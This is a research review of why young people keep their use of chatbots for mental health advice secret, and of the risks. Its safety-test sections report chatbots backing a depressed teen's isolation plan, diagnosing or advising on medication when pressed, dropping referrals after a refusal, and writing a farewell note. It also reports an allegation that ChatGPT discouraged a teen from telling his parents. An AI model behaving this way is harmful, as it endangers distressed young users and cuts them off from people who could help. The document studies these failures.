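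In KSL's *Teen-parent disconnect on how much emotional support youths get*, the psychiatrist Frank Anderson blames social media. He says that parents are largely unaware of what their children see there and that teenagers think their parents are clueless. This is plausible, but the comparison between parents and teenagers doesn't test it. The simpler explanations about interviewers and definitions probably account for part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the difference between 3% and 20%.

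### Telling someone about distress or about a chatbot

Utah's 38.8% can't be compared directly with the 63.3% of users in the RAND-led survey who had told no one, because telling someone about despair is different from telling them about using a chatbot. The two figures therefore don't show that young people are more secretive about chatbots than about despair. A girl might tell her father that she has been miserable for weeks but never mention that she asked ChatGPT about it. She would count as having talked to someone in Utah and as having told no one in the RAND-led survey. A boy who tells a friend that he asked Gemini to calm him down before a game, but never says how hopeless he has felt all winter, would count as having told someone in the RAND-led survey but not in Utah.

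The two figures also describe different groups. Utah's covers school students who had felt very sad, hopeless or suicidal, while the national figure also includes young adults and people with passing worries. A student in despair has a far stronger reason to speak, and possibly more fear of doing so. The 24-point difference between the figures therefore can't be used to measure how much harder it is to talk about chatbots.

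A better comparison would put both questions to the same distressed students. Utah is well placed to do this. Mary Johnstun, who oversees SHARP, told Deseret News that the next survey will include new questions to track the CHAT campaign, such as whether students feel they can talk to an adult in their family. If the survey also asked whether students had sought advice from a chatbot and whether anyone knew, the state could find out how often those who don't talk about their feelings also tell no one that they asked a chatbot for advice.

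## Why young people do not tell

The RAND-led team did not ask users who had told no one why they kept quiet, so any explanation has to draw on other research. For decades, psychologists have studied what adolescents tell their parents, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups reported why young people turn to chatbots for help. The newer research is closer to the subject, but a reason for using a chatbot isn't necessarily a reason for keeping quiet about it. For example, a student who opens ChatGPT at four in the morning because everyone else is asleep may not mind telling a parent about it later.

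### What adolescents tell their parents

Psychologists used to advise parents to keep a close watch on their children, because closely monitored teenagers got into less trouble. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that this evidence was flawed because researchers had typically measured monitoring by how much parents knew about their child's life, without asking how they had found out. A mother might know where her son spent Friday night because she checked, or because he told her.

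Stattin and Kerr studied 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, separating what the children volunteered from what parents learned through efforts such as asking questions or setting rules. Parents' knowledge came mostly from what their children volunteered, and this source was also the most closely linked to whether the children broke rules or had contact with the police. These findings held for boys and girls, for parents' and children's answers, and for children with and without behavior problems. Later research has largely agreed. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* reports that a vast literature finds adolescents' disclosure to be the strongest predictor of what parents know.

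The practical conclusion that parents should rely less on surveillance is more contested. Stattin and Kerr surveyed families only once, so they could not tell whether openness keeps teenagers out of trouble or teenagers in trouble stop talking. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, which followed changes within families, found that when adolescents told their parents more, their delinquency later fell, and that when their delinquency fell, they later told their parents more. An earlier study of the same kind had found neither effect. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* that it was premature to conclude that parents have little influence, since parents may affect how much their children tell them.

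In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that most of what parents know comes from what their children tell them, but argue that monitoring can do more than inform parents. A teenager who knows that a parent could check her location may behave differently even if the parent never looks. The team found three studies that had tested this. By their calculation, parents' knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of the link between monitoring and how the children fared. The 6% appears to be an error, since the coefficients in their table give 39%, but that still leaves most of the link unexplained. But in the largest study, of 3,998 high school students, more monitoring went with more substance use once parents' knowledge was held constant, perhaps because parents check up on children they already suspect.

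The Swedish teenagers Stattin and Kerr studied had no smartphones. Parents today can read a chat log, so surveillance could reveal more than it did then. But parents may still miss requests for comfort. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums, all about young people's use of AI companions or of other chatbots for company and support. Emotional support and advice came up in 31% of the teenagers' posts and 19% of the parents' posts. The parents wrote most often about romantic and sexual chat (36%).

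Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice chatbot use that leaves a trace, such as hours of late-night use, or that stands out in a log, such as explicit messages. Venting about a fight with a friend does neither, so parents are more likely to miss it. This is plausible, although parents may also be more inclined to ask strangers for help when they find sexual messages than when they find sad ones. If the argument is right, parents depend on being told about emotional support even more than about other uses.

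### Not mentioning and concealing

Adolescents generally accept that parents may make rules about safety, but many consider friendships, tastes and private feelings their own business. How much they tell their parents about their friends, for example, depends partly on whether they think their parents have a right to know.

Teenagers disagree about how much their parents should monitor them. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* asked 519 people aged 12 to 17 how their parents' monitoring compared with that of a "good parent" in areas such as phone use, health and money. Depending on the area, 8.5% to 23.8% thought their parents should monitor them less, and 5.5% to 25.8% thought they should monitor them more. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less than those who were content with the current level. So teenagers who tell their parents little may want to be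 left alone, but they may also feel that their parents take too little interest.

A conversation with a chatbot about mental health is hard to classify as either a personal matter or a safety matter. The same chat can include a quarrel with a friend, which most teenagers consider personal, and thoughts of self-harm, which are plainly about safety. A parent may see the whole conversation as a safety matter, while the teenager may see it as private. This is an inference from research on other subjects, since none of these studies covered chatbots.

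A young person who considers a matter private may never bring it up, while one who wants to conceal it may delete a chat or lie when a parent asks. The RAND-led survey counted both as telling no one. Some possible reasons for not telling, such as fear of punishment, would lead to concealment, while others would explain only why the subject never came up. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* describes keeping secrets as normal in adolescence, particularly when teenagers expect bad consequences, and says it depends partly on how much teenagers and their parents trust each other.

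### Stigma and embarrassment

The clearest accounts of stigma come from teenagers in serious distress. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves. Nearly all said self-injury carried a stigma, and many feared people would judge or misunderstand them. One had never told a therapist and had lied on every mental health questionnaire. Some found it easier to open up to ChatGPT because it was not human. The researchers did not require parents' consent because many such adolescents have not told their parents. This meant they could reach teenagers whom RAND's panel, which signs teenagers up through their parents, may well miss.

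Several of the teenagers were also embarrassed about using a chatbot at all. One said "I'll admit it" before describing conversations with ChatGPT, and another called the habit "really dumb" but surprisingly helpful when there was nobody else to talk to. These remarks are some of the most direct evidence available because they concern the chatbot itself. But the interviews ended in April 2025, and this embarrassment may be fading as chatbots become ordinary. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer American teenagers call chatbots "creepy" than two years earlier.

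A survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17 may also point to stigma. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports that children who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to ask a chatbot for help as those who had been bullied online. Shame could explain the difference, but so could the fact that bullying often has witnesses, who may already be offering help. The RAND-led survey team suggests in Psychiatric News that chatbots may let young people avoid the stigma of telling adults or peers, but its survey did not test this.

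### Worrying or burdening other people

Young people often say that they use chatbots to avoid burdening others. Hopelab, a youth mental health nonprofit, and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026 for Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). Several didn't want to unload their problems on friends and family who might be under stress themselves. One young adult had been confiding in a friend about trouble with a partner until the friend went through a breakup and could no longer bear to hear about it. Out of respect for the friend, the young adult turned to a chatbot.

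The Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection, found something similar in a larger survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24, according to The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*. Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the research, says loneliness and number of friends barely predict whether someone will come to depend on AI. Feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to are much better predictors.

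But feeling like a burden can't be the whole explanation. In the same survey, 57% of young people from low-income households felt like a burden to others, compared with 42% of those from high-income households, yet the low-income group was three times less likely to use AI. The feeling may better predict which users come to depend on a chatbot than who tries one.

These users mostly describe wanting to spare their friends. There is less evidence that they want to avoid worrying a parent, although Hopelab does mention family. The teenagers Ramirez and colleagues interviewed were afraid of what worried adults would do. One found it terrifying to tell people because they would have to tell others, and it could "spiral into a big thing." Some held back even in therapy because they believed the therapist would have to inform their parents, a confidentiality problem that also arises in medical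 care. These fears concerned self-injury, and a teenager with an ordinary worry about exams has less reason to feel them.

### Disapproval and losing access

Only 18% of parents in Pew's survey would accept a teenager asking a chatbot for emotional support, so a teenager who expects a parent to disapprove will usually be right. But teenagers may not know what their parents think. In the Rithm Project's survey, 61% of young people said their parents rarely or never talked to them about AI. When adults do raise the subject, the researchers told The 74, they almost always talk about cheating and plagiarism and rarely about relationships. A teenager who has heard only warnings about cheating might reasonably guess that a parent would be even less happy about a chatbot conversation about loneliness. Rajesh thinks honest conversation requires some sign that the adult "isn't going to freak out."

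The interviews support this explanation less than they seem to. Young people repeatedly told Hopelab that a chatbot wouldn't judge them, and three-quarters of American teenagers in the survey by Bickham and colleagues described a chatbot they often used as nonjudgmental. In Hopelab's examples, however, young people fear being judged for the problems they describe. They don't say they expect anyone to object to their using a chatbot.

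Fear of losing the phone or the app is the least documented reason, and the closest evidence comes from parents. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues analyzed, 39% of those from parenting forums described restricting a child's use, 37% described supervising it, and only 3% described a parent using the chatbot with the child. Teenagers therefore have some reason to expect a ban if they tell a parent. But these were only 139 posts, mostly by parents worried enough to post, and the risk they raised most often was sexual content. Parents might respond quite differently to a child who asks a chatbot about exam nerves.

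Some children probably hide their chats to avoid losing access to AI, though how many do so is unknown. Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that one in five children who used AI thought it would be hard to go a month without it, and adolescents tend to keep secrets when they expect bad consequences.

### Privacy

Young people often mention privacy, and they usually mean privacy from people they know. One woman told Hopelab that she was comfortable telling a chatbot "literally anything" because it was not a person who could use the information against her. Another young adult believed that a ChatGPT log could simply be deleted and couldn't harm anyone. Hopelab notes that such users overlook the company that runs the chatbot, which has its own uses for the data and may suffer a breach. Their confidence makes more sense if they are worried about classmates and relatives finding out.

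Some users like chatbots largely because they don't have to tell anyone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who valued getting support without waiting for permission, an appointment or another person. The researchers suggest that this suits teenagers who still need guidance but want more independence from adults. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers who used Character.AI said they could not share their struggles with people they knew offline. Both studies focus on heavy use of companion chatbots, so secrecy probably matters less to someone who occasionally consults ChatGPT than these findings suggest.

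*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed 73 Belgian students who had all used chatbots for this purpose and let them choose several reasons.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of students |
|---|---|
| It is always available | 63.0% |
| It is easier to talk to than a real person | 46.6% |
| Anonymity | 32.9% |
| They use chatbots for everything, including mental health | 28.8% |
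| It offers good support | 24.7% |
| It is free or cheaper than professional help | 19.2% |

Only a third chose anonymity, about half as many as chose availability. Nearly half found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person. Jaren Doby, a therapist quoted in *How AI is changing and challenging healthcare access* (Williams, 2026), also has the impression that many young people find this easier than telling a parent, friend or therapist. The participants were psychology students aged 18 to 27, mostly women, who received course credit. Younger teenagers, who live with the people they might want privacy from, could well choose anonymity more often.

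### Too trivial to mention

Some users may also tell no one because they have little to tell. Most of the Belgian students (68.5%) rarely talked to a chatbot about their mental health, and for 81% a typical conversation lasted 15 minutes or less. The 28.8% who said they used chatbots for everything may not see a question about stress as a separate activity worth mentioning. In the RAND-led survey, too, most users sought advice less than once a month.

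Some young people ask chatbots about ordinary worries, and they may not tell anyone about these chats because they seem too minor to mention. A teenage boy told Hopelab that he had asked a chatbot how to stay calm before an important soccer game, because his father's advice to focus on the game wasn't working. Even one of the teenagers who self-injured used a chatbot for "minutiae" that didn't seem worth bothering another person with. This explanation is an inference, because nobody asked the boy whether he had told his father about the chatbot, or why not.

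This explanation fits occasional users, who are the majority, better than the other explanations do, but it is a poor fit for someone who asks a chatbot every night about feeling hopeless.

### Whether they also keep the problem to themselves

Many young people who don't mention the chatbot may still talk to someone about what is bothering them. Bickham and colleagues surveyed roughly 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. Among American teenagers who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, 72% had also asked a parent about the same topic and 68% had asked a friend. The topics included college plans and daily routines as well as mental health. Teenagers will more readily ask a parent about college than about despair, so the share who asked a parent about mental health may be lower. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that teenagers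 generally go to chatbots because they can't talk to their parents.

Heavy users seem to find people harder to talk to. Among American teenagers who used a chatbot daily, 65% said talking to it was easier or more comfortable than talking to a real person, compared with 36% of less frequent users. It is unclear whether shy teenagers use chatbots more or frequent use makes people seem more difficult by comparison.

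The Rithm Project found a similar division among the 18% of young people who relied on AI for emotional support. Most of the group it called "social processors" always had someone to turn to offline. Only 7% of the other group, the "private processors," felt they always had someone, according to Freeland Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data*. Both groups used AI in much the same way, so a parent who knows only that a child confides in ChatGPT cannot tell which group the child belongs to.

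Desmond Patton, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies technology and young people's mental health, told the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers* that he sees their use of chatbots for advice as a story about "access, trust, and unmet need" as well as technology. In Scary Mommy's *1 In 5 Teens Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health Advice*, he urges adults to notice where young people "feel safe enough to be honest." If a daughter tells a chatbot what she won't tell her parents, Patton would have them ask what makes honesty feel risky at home.

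This is an expert's interpretation, and he cites no test of it. It fits the private processors and the teenagers who feared that telling an adult would set off a crisis. It fits the boy with the soccer game less well, because he had already talked to his father and wanted better advice.

### How direct the evidence is

The evidence about chatbots is most direct for stigma, not wanting to burden others and the wish for privacy, because young people have named all three themselves. But they were nearly always explaining why they confided in a chatbot, not why they told no one about it. The closest to a stated reason for not telling comes from Ramirez and colleagues' study of 21 teenagers, a few of whom felt embarrassed about using ChatGPT.

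Young people may not mention these chats because they seem trivial, an explanation based on how briefly and rarely most people use chatbots for mental health advice. They may also expect disapproval or fear losing access, but this is inferred from research on other secrets and from what parents say they would accept or forbid. The idea that teenagers consider these chats outside their parents' authority is likewise inferred from studies of friendships and everyday monitoring. A survey could test all of these explanations by asking users who had told no one whether they had avoided the subject or it had just never come up.

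## What changes when no one else knows

A student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam probably loses nothing by keeping it quiet. Silence matters more if the advice is bad or the student is getting worse or needs treatment, because another person could correct the advice, notice the decline or arrange care. Nobody has measured how often young people are worse off for telling no one. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or whether they seek help. It suggests that the effects may depend on whether parents know, but nobody has tested this.

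Researchers have tested how chatbots respond to simulated teenagers. These tests show which mistakes a parent or friend would need to catch, but they can't measure the harm of telling no one.

### Bad advice that nobody corrects

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, to support plans that any competent therapist would oppose. The chatbots supported the plans in 19 of 60 cases. Nine of the ten supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to spend a month in her bedroom talking only to her AI friends, even though Clark had told them she had stopped her medication and cut off her friends and family. Some offered to draft a letter to her parents defending the plan. Parents who received such a letter without knowing about the chatbot might think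 it expressed their daughter's own considered view.

All ten chatbots opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine, so they did better when the danger was obvious. The test was small, though. Clark also pressed the chatbots to take a position and praised them for being supportive, which may have made them more agreeable.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) was a much larger test on newer models. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the scenarios both without special instructions and with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and encourage support from trusted people.

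The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Both figures overstate the risk in a single conversation because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of a scenario's roughly nine versions. In individual versions where the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rate was 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it.

Even with the prompt, the chatbots broke the rule against diagnosing mental health conditions in 60% of the cases where it applied. They broke it more often when the teenager kept pushing. In one scenario, a chatbot avoided a diagnosis when the teenager accepted its first answer, but diagnosed depression by the seventh message when the teenager persisted. The rule covers any diagnosis, right or wrong, but a teenager who tells nobody about a wrong diagnosis may go on believing it.

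Another person may also know things the chatbot never asks about. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reports that two chatbots answered questions about eating and weight with friendly lists of advice, without asking for more context. They discouraged rapid weight loss, but a mother who knew her son had skipped dinner all week would understand his question differently.

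Some real teenagers report much worse advice. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on how they interpreted the replies, and it seems high given that all of Clark's chatbots firmly opposed explicit self-harm. It is less surprising given a test in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, used the profile of a fictional 13-year-old. According to Zuromski and colleagues, 44% of the responses in that test contained harmful content.

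Users may not realize they need a second opinion. People seldom check advice they already like, and 91.7% of users in the RAND-led survey found the advice helpful.

### A decline that nobody notices

Chatbots have gotten better at responding when a teenager says outright that they want to die. Zuromski and colleagues found that chatbots do worse when the signs are indirect or spread over several messages, which is how adolescents often express distress. This finding comes from simulations, because none of the studies they reviewed had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

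The newer models have the same weakness, and a company apparently can't fix it with a prompt. In the test by Mock and colleagues, the prompt reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%.

The table shows how often some of the models failed the criteria on acute harms, such as suicide, abuse, eating disorders and dangerous drug use.

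| Model | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.0% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (minimal reasoning) | 33.5% | 19.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 51.8% | 48.5% |

A teenager's risk therefore depends a good deal on which chatbot they use. But the researchers tested the models directly, and the apps that teenagers use may have extra safeguards. The scoring is also debatable, because the scoring model's ratings of chatbot responses matched clinicians' ratings only moderately, and the clinicians often disagreed among themselves.

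Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. In 30% of opening messages, this reasoning included a warning sign but didn't treat it as a risk. Recognizing the risk helped little unless the chatbot also planned all the necessary steps. Replies failed 66% of the time when the chatbot didn't recognize the risk in its reasoning, 58% when it recognized the risk but planned only some of the steps, and 14% when it planned all of them.

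Companion chatbots tend to do worse than general-purpose ones. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of chatbots in mid-2026, using 960 conversations with simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Character.AI and Replika produced at least five harmful behaviors in 58% to 95% of conversations, depending on the character and the stage of the crisis, compared with 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. But Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as the companions, so the type of chatbot is only a rough guide to safety. Only two of the six simulated users were teenagers, and the published rates combine all six. Character.AI had also closed its open-ended chat to minors by mid-2026, though a teenager could still lie about their age.

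Someone who lives with a teenager can notice things that never appear in a chat, such as uneaten meals or a light on at three in the morning. But they may misread these signs, and parents are often too optimistic about how their teenager is doing.

### Care that nobody arranges

A chatbot can tell a 14-year-old to see a therapist, but an adult usually has to find one, pay and drive there. Many chatbots don't make that recommendation. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots with simulated teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug problems. Two pediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. In 90% of conversations, general-purpose chatbots recognized that the teenager needed further care, and in 73% they gave a specific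 referral. For companion chatbots, the figures were 40% and 11%.

Those results date from the first half of 2025. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models with 840 written descriptions of how a person felt, none specifically from teenagers. The models recommended professional help far more often for mild symptoms of depression or anxiety than for none, but differed greatly in how they responded as symptoms became more severe. Telling a model to play a fictional character made it recommend help much less often. A teenager who confides in a chatbot playing an anime character may therefore hear less about getting help than one who types the same words into an ordinary chat.

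A referral is also easy to ignore. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None had contacted a crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Nobody has studied whether young people follow such suggestions.

When a teenager refuses help, a parent can try again the next day or call a doctor anyway, but chatbots often drop the subject. In the reasoning that Mock and colleagues examined, the usual explanation for skipping a safety step was that the teenager had refused. One example was "doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it." Pushing too hard might end the conversation, but studies of human-led suicide prevention suggest that gently challenging a person's reluctance makes them more likely to accept help.

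This worry applies to only some users, since nearly half of the English students who used AI for mental health support had also received help from formal services.

It is also unclear whether chatbots delay treatment. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* presents the delay as a finding from product tests, but testing a chatbot's replies can't measure when anyone seeks help. Zuromski and colleagues call the delay only a possibility, since a young person who feels understood by a chatbot may think they are getting enough help.

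### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the months before her death, drawing on an interview with her mother, Laura Reiley, and nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT.

Rottenberg had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2024. She told them she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. They helped her find a therapist and consulted doctors about her physical complaints. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. But her parents, therapist and best friend did not know she was suicidal. She had told only ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry.

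Rottenberg asked the chatbot about psychiatric drugs, including doses and interactions, and Reiley was furious to discover that it had answered as if it were a qualified professional. Rottenberg's father or doctors could have checked those answers if they had known about them. Her parents noticed that she was struggling but put her anxiety down to job hunting. They also saw her on her phone in the mornings, but it didn't occur to them that she was spending hours with a chatbot.

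Rottenberg already had a therapist, but her therapist didn't know what she was telling ChatGPT. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a long list of steps, including talking to a therapist and calling 988, the national crisis line. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, says ChatGPT should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist. ChatGPT also refused at first to write a farewell note but later wrote one. Mock and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models, which more often gave in on diagnosis and medication when a simulated teenager persisted.

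Reiley believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress and "she might be alive today." That is possible, but nobody can know. Reiley also says her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart, and people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. Just telling her parents that she used ChatGPT might not have helped either, because she used it mostly for things like recipes and job applications, and they could easily have assumed that was all.

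Her case shows that someone can hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist and an attentive, expert family while describing them at length to a chatbot, but it doesn't show how common this is. The log became known because she died and her friend later looked through her laptop, whereas someone who confides in ChatGPT and then tells a therapist doesn't make the news.

Rottenberg's case is even weaker evidence about teenagers. She was an adult who could decide how much her parents knew about her treatment, while a 15-year-old's parents have more say over treatment. She also used a version of ChatGPT from before the safety changes that OpenAI says it has since made. But most teenagers live with their parents, as Rottenberg did that winter, and her parents still didn't learn what she was telling ChatGPT.

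The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in 2025, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues repeat this as fact, but their source is the foundation named after him. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's allegation and OpenAI's count could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and discourage talking to a parent in another.

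### Loneliness

Confiding in a chatbot could also reduce a young person's contact with people who might notice a problem. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

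The researchers say that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI may affect people's social lives, or that something else may explain both, so the finding doesn't show that AI made these users lonely. Most of them also had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents did, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friend.

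An experiment gives better evidence about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with people, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the study doesn't show whether a teenager who stopped asking a chatbot about panic attacks would turn to a friend or ask nobody.

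### What privacy makes possible

Some young people would tell no one if they didn't tell a chatbot. Some of the self-injuring teenagers Ramirez and colleagues interviewed found ChatGPT easier to open up to than a person. In an 11-country survey by Young life, a Christian youth organization, most young people with an AI companion said it was easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

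Telling a parent can also be dangerous. The child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) agreed that chatbots should direct young people to trusted human support, but the researchers warn that a guardian may be the person causing the harm. A teenager in that situation may need a private way to ask for help, and a chatbot could direct them to a crisis line or youth charity.

Chatbots sometimes encourage users to talk to people. In one of the conversations Mock and colleagues published, a simulated 14-year-old had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months. The chatbot said it couldn't replace a person, suggested telling someone trustworthy about the nightly chats, and offered a sentence to start with. Later, after repeated requests, it told the teenager "I love you."

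There is little evidence on whether such suggestions work. Bickham and colleagues found that most American teenagers who asked a chatbot for personal advice had also asked a parent about the same topic, but this doesn't show that they did so because of the chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of university students who used an AI companion said it had kept them from attempting suicide. That figure reflects only what the students believed, and no comparable research exists for younger users, but even a small share could mean many lives saved.

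The evidence of benefit is better for programs built for mental health. Benson and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which one such program, Therabot, measurably helped people with depression. Its users were adults, and clinicians and researchers monitored their conversations and could step in. The evidence for teenagers is weaker. The small REALbot trial was inconclusive, and *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* cites another trial in which adolescents and young adults often found a chatbot's content irrelevant or too generic.

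## What clinicians told parents to do, and the evidence for it

Clinicians who commented on the survey mostly told parents to start by asking their child about chatbots, staying calm and listening. The researchers also want parents to ask, according to RAND. Clinicians disagree about what parents should do next, particularly about whether they should check a child's devices. No trial appears to have tested whether a conversation about chatbots makes a young person safer or more open. The advice is based on clinical experience, and the relevant research mostly covers what teenagers tell their parents about other things, such as friends and alcohol.

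*New research raises concerns over teens using AI for mental health support* (Krueger, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of children had not talked with their parents about AI safety.

### Starting the conversation

Todd Thatcher is a psychiatrist and vice president of medical services at Valley Behavioral Health in Utah. In KSL's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI*, published on 14 September 2026, he advises parents not to confront a teenager or start with a warning about technology. "The last thing you want to do is lecture," he says. He suggests that parents ask questions and listen, perhaps by mentioning the survey at the dinner table and asking what their children's friends are doing. He also advises them to emphasize human connection.

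Asking about friends lets a child describe what people at school do with ChatGPT, and see how the parent reacts, before deciding whether to say anything personal. The child may also know a fair amount about friends' use, since users in the RAND-led survey had told friends more often than adults. But a child can talk about friends at length without mentioning doing the same thing.

Steven Schlozman, a child psychiatrist, suggests a more direct opening. In University of Vermont Health's *When Teens Turn to Chatbots for Connection* (2026), which is mainly about emotional and romantic attachments to chatbots, he recommends curiosity rather than panic. The article advises parents not to start with "So you're dating a chatbot?" and suggests asking "What is the best advice you have received from a chatbot?" instead. A parent can then ask how often the chatbot gets things wrong and whether the teenager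 ever feels worse after using it. This order makes some sense because the teenager can describe something good before the parent asks about harm.

In UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, clinical psychologists Phoebe Moore and Megan Kelly and child psychiatrist Yael Dvir tell parents to assume that their teenager uses chatbots. They suggest asking "When you use chatbots like ChatGPT, what do you talk about?" because "Do you talk to chatbots?" may sound judgmental. They then suggest asking whether anything in a chat has felt uncomfortable or confusing, and how the teenager uses chatbots when upset.

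Their assumption is reasonable for chatbot use in general, which 64% of American teenagers reported in Pew's survey, but much weaker for emotional support, which only 12% had sought from chatbots. If a parent asks a daughter what she tells ChatGPT when she is upset, she may answer "nothing," and that may be true.

Other advisers suggest the plain question. *Are AI chatbots safe for kids?*, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, tells parents to "listen to learn" and to ask whether their children have used chatbots for fun or friendship. Kids Mental Health Foundation's *What Parents Should Know About AI and Kids' Mental Health* also suggests asking whether a child has used one and what it was like. None of these sources compares the two wordings. A teenager can end the conversation by answering no to the plain question, but a 12-year-old who has never used a chatbot might find the other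 wording odd.

### Whether asking gets answers

Psychologists call parents' questions solicitation, and they usually measure it by how often parents ask about things like friends and free time. Stattin and Kerr found that parents learned more from what their children volunteered than from asking. Asking might still help by making children more willing to volunteer things later, but two studies that followed families over time reached different results on whether it does.

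*A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* covered 1,215 adolescents in eight countries. Those whose parents asked more questions told their parents more at the time. But once the researchers accounted for rules, psychological control and how much the adolescents were already telling their parents, questions did not predict how much they told them later. Rules did not predict it either. Questions did predict more disclosure in one analysis, which looked only at what adolescents volunteered. Adolescents who felt overcontrolled went on to tell their parents less.

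The other study, *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, compared each family with itself. When parents started asking more, their children told them more, and parents also asked more when their children told them more. Parents want to know what would happen if they began asking more questions. Comparing talkative families with quiet ones can't show this, because some families simply talk more than others. Comparing a family with itself largely avoids that problem, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A week's holiday together, for example, could easily increase both the questions and the answers.

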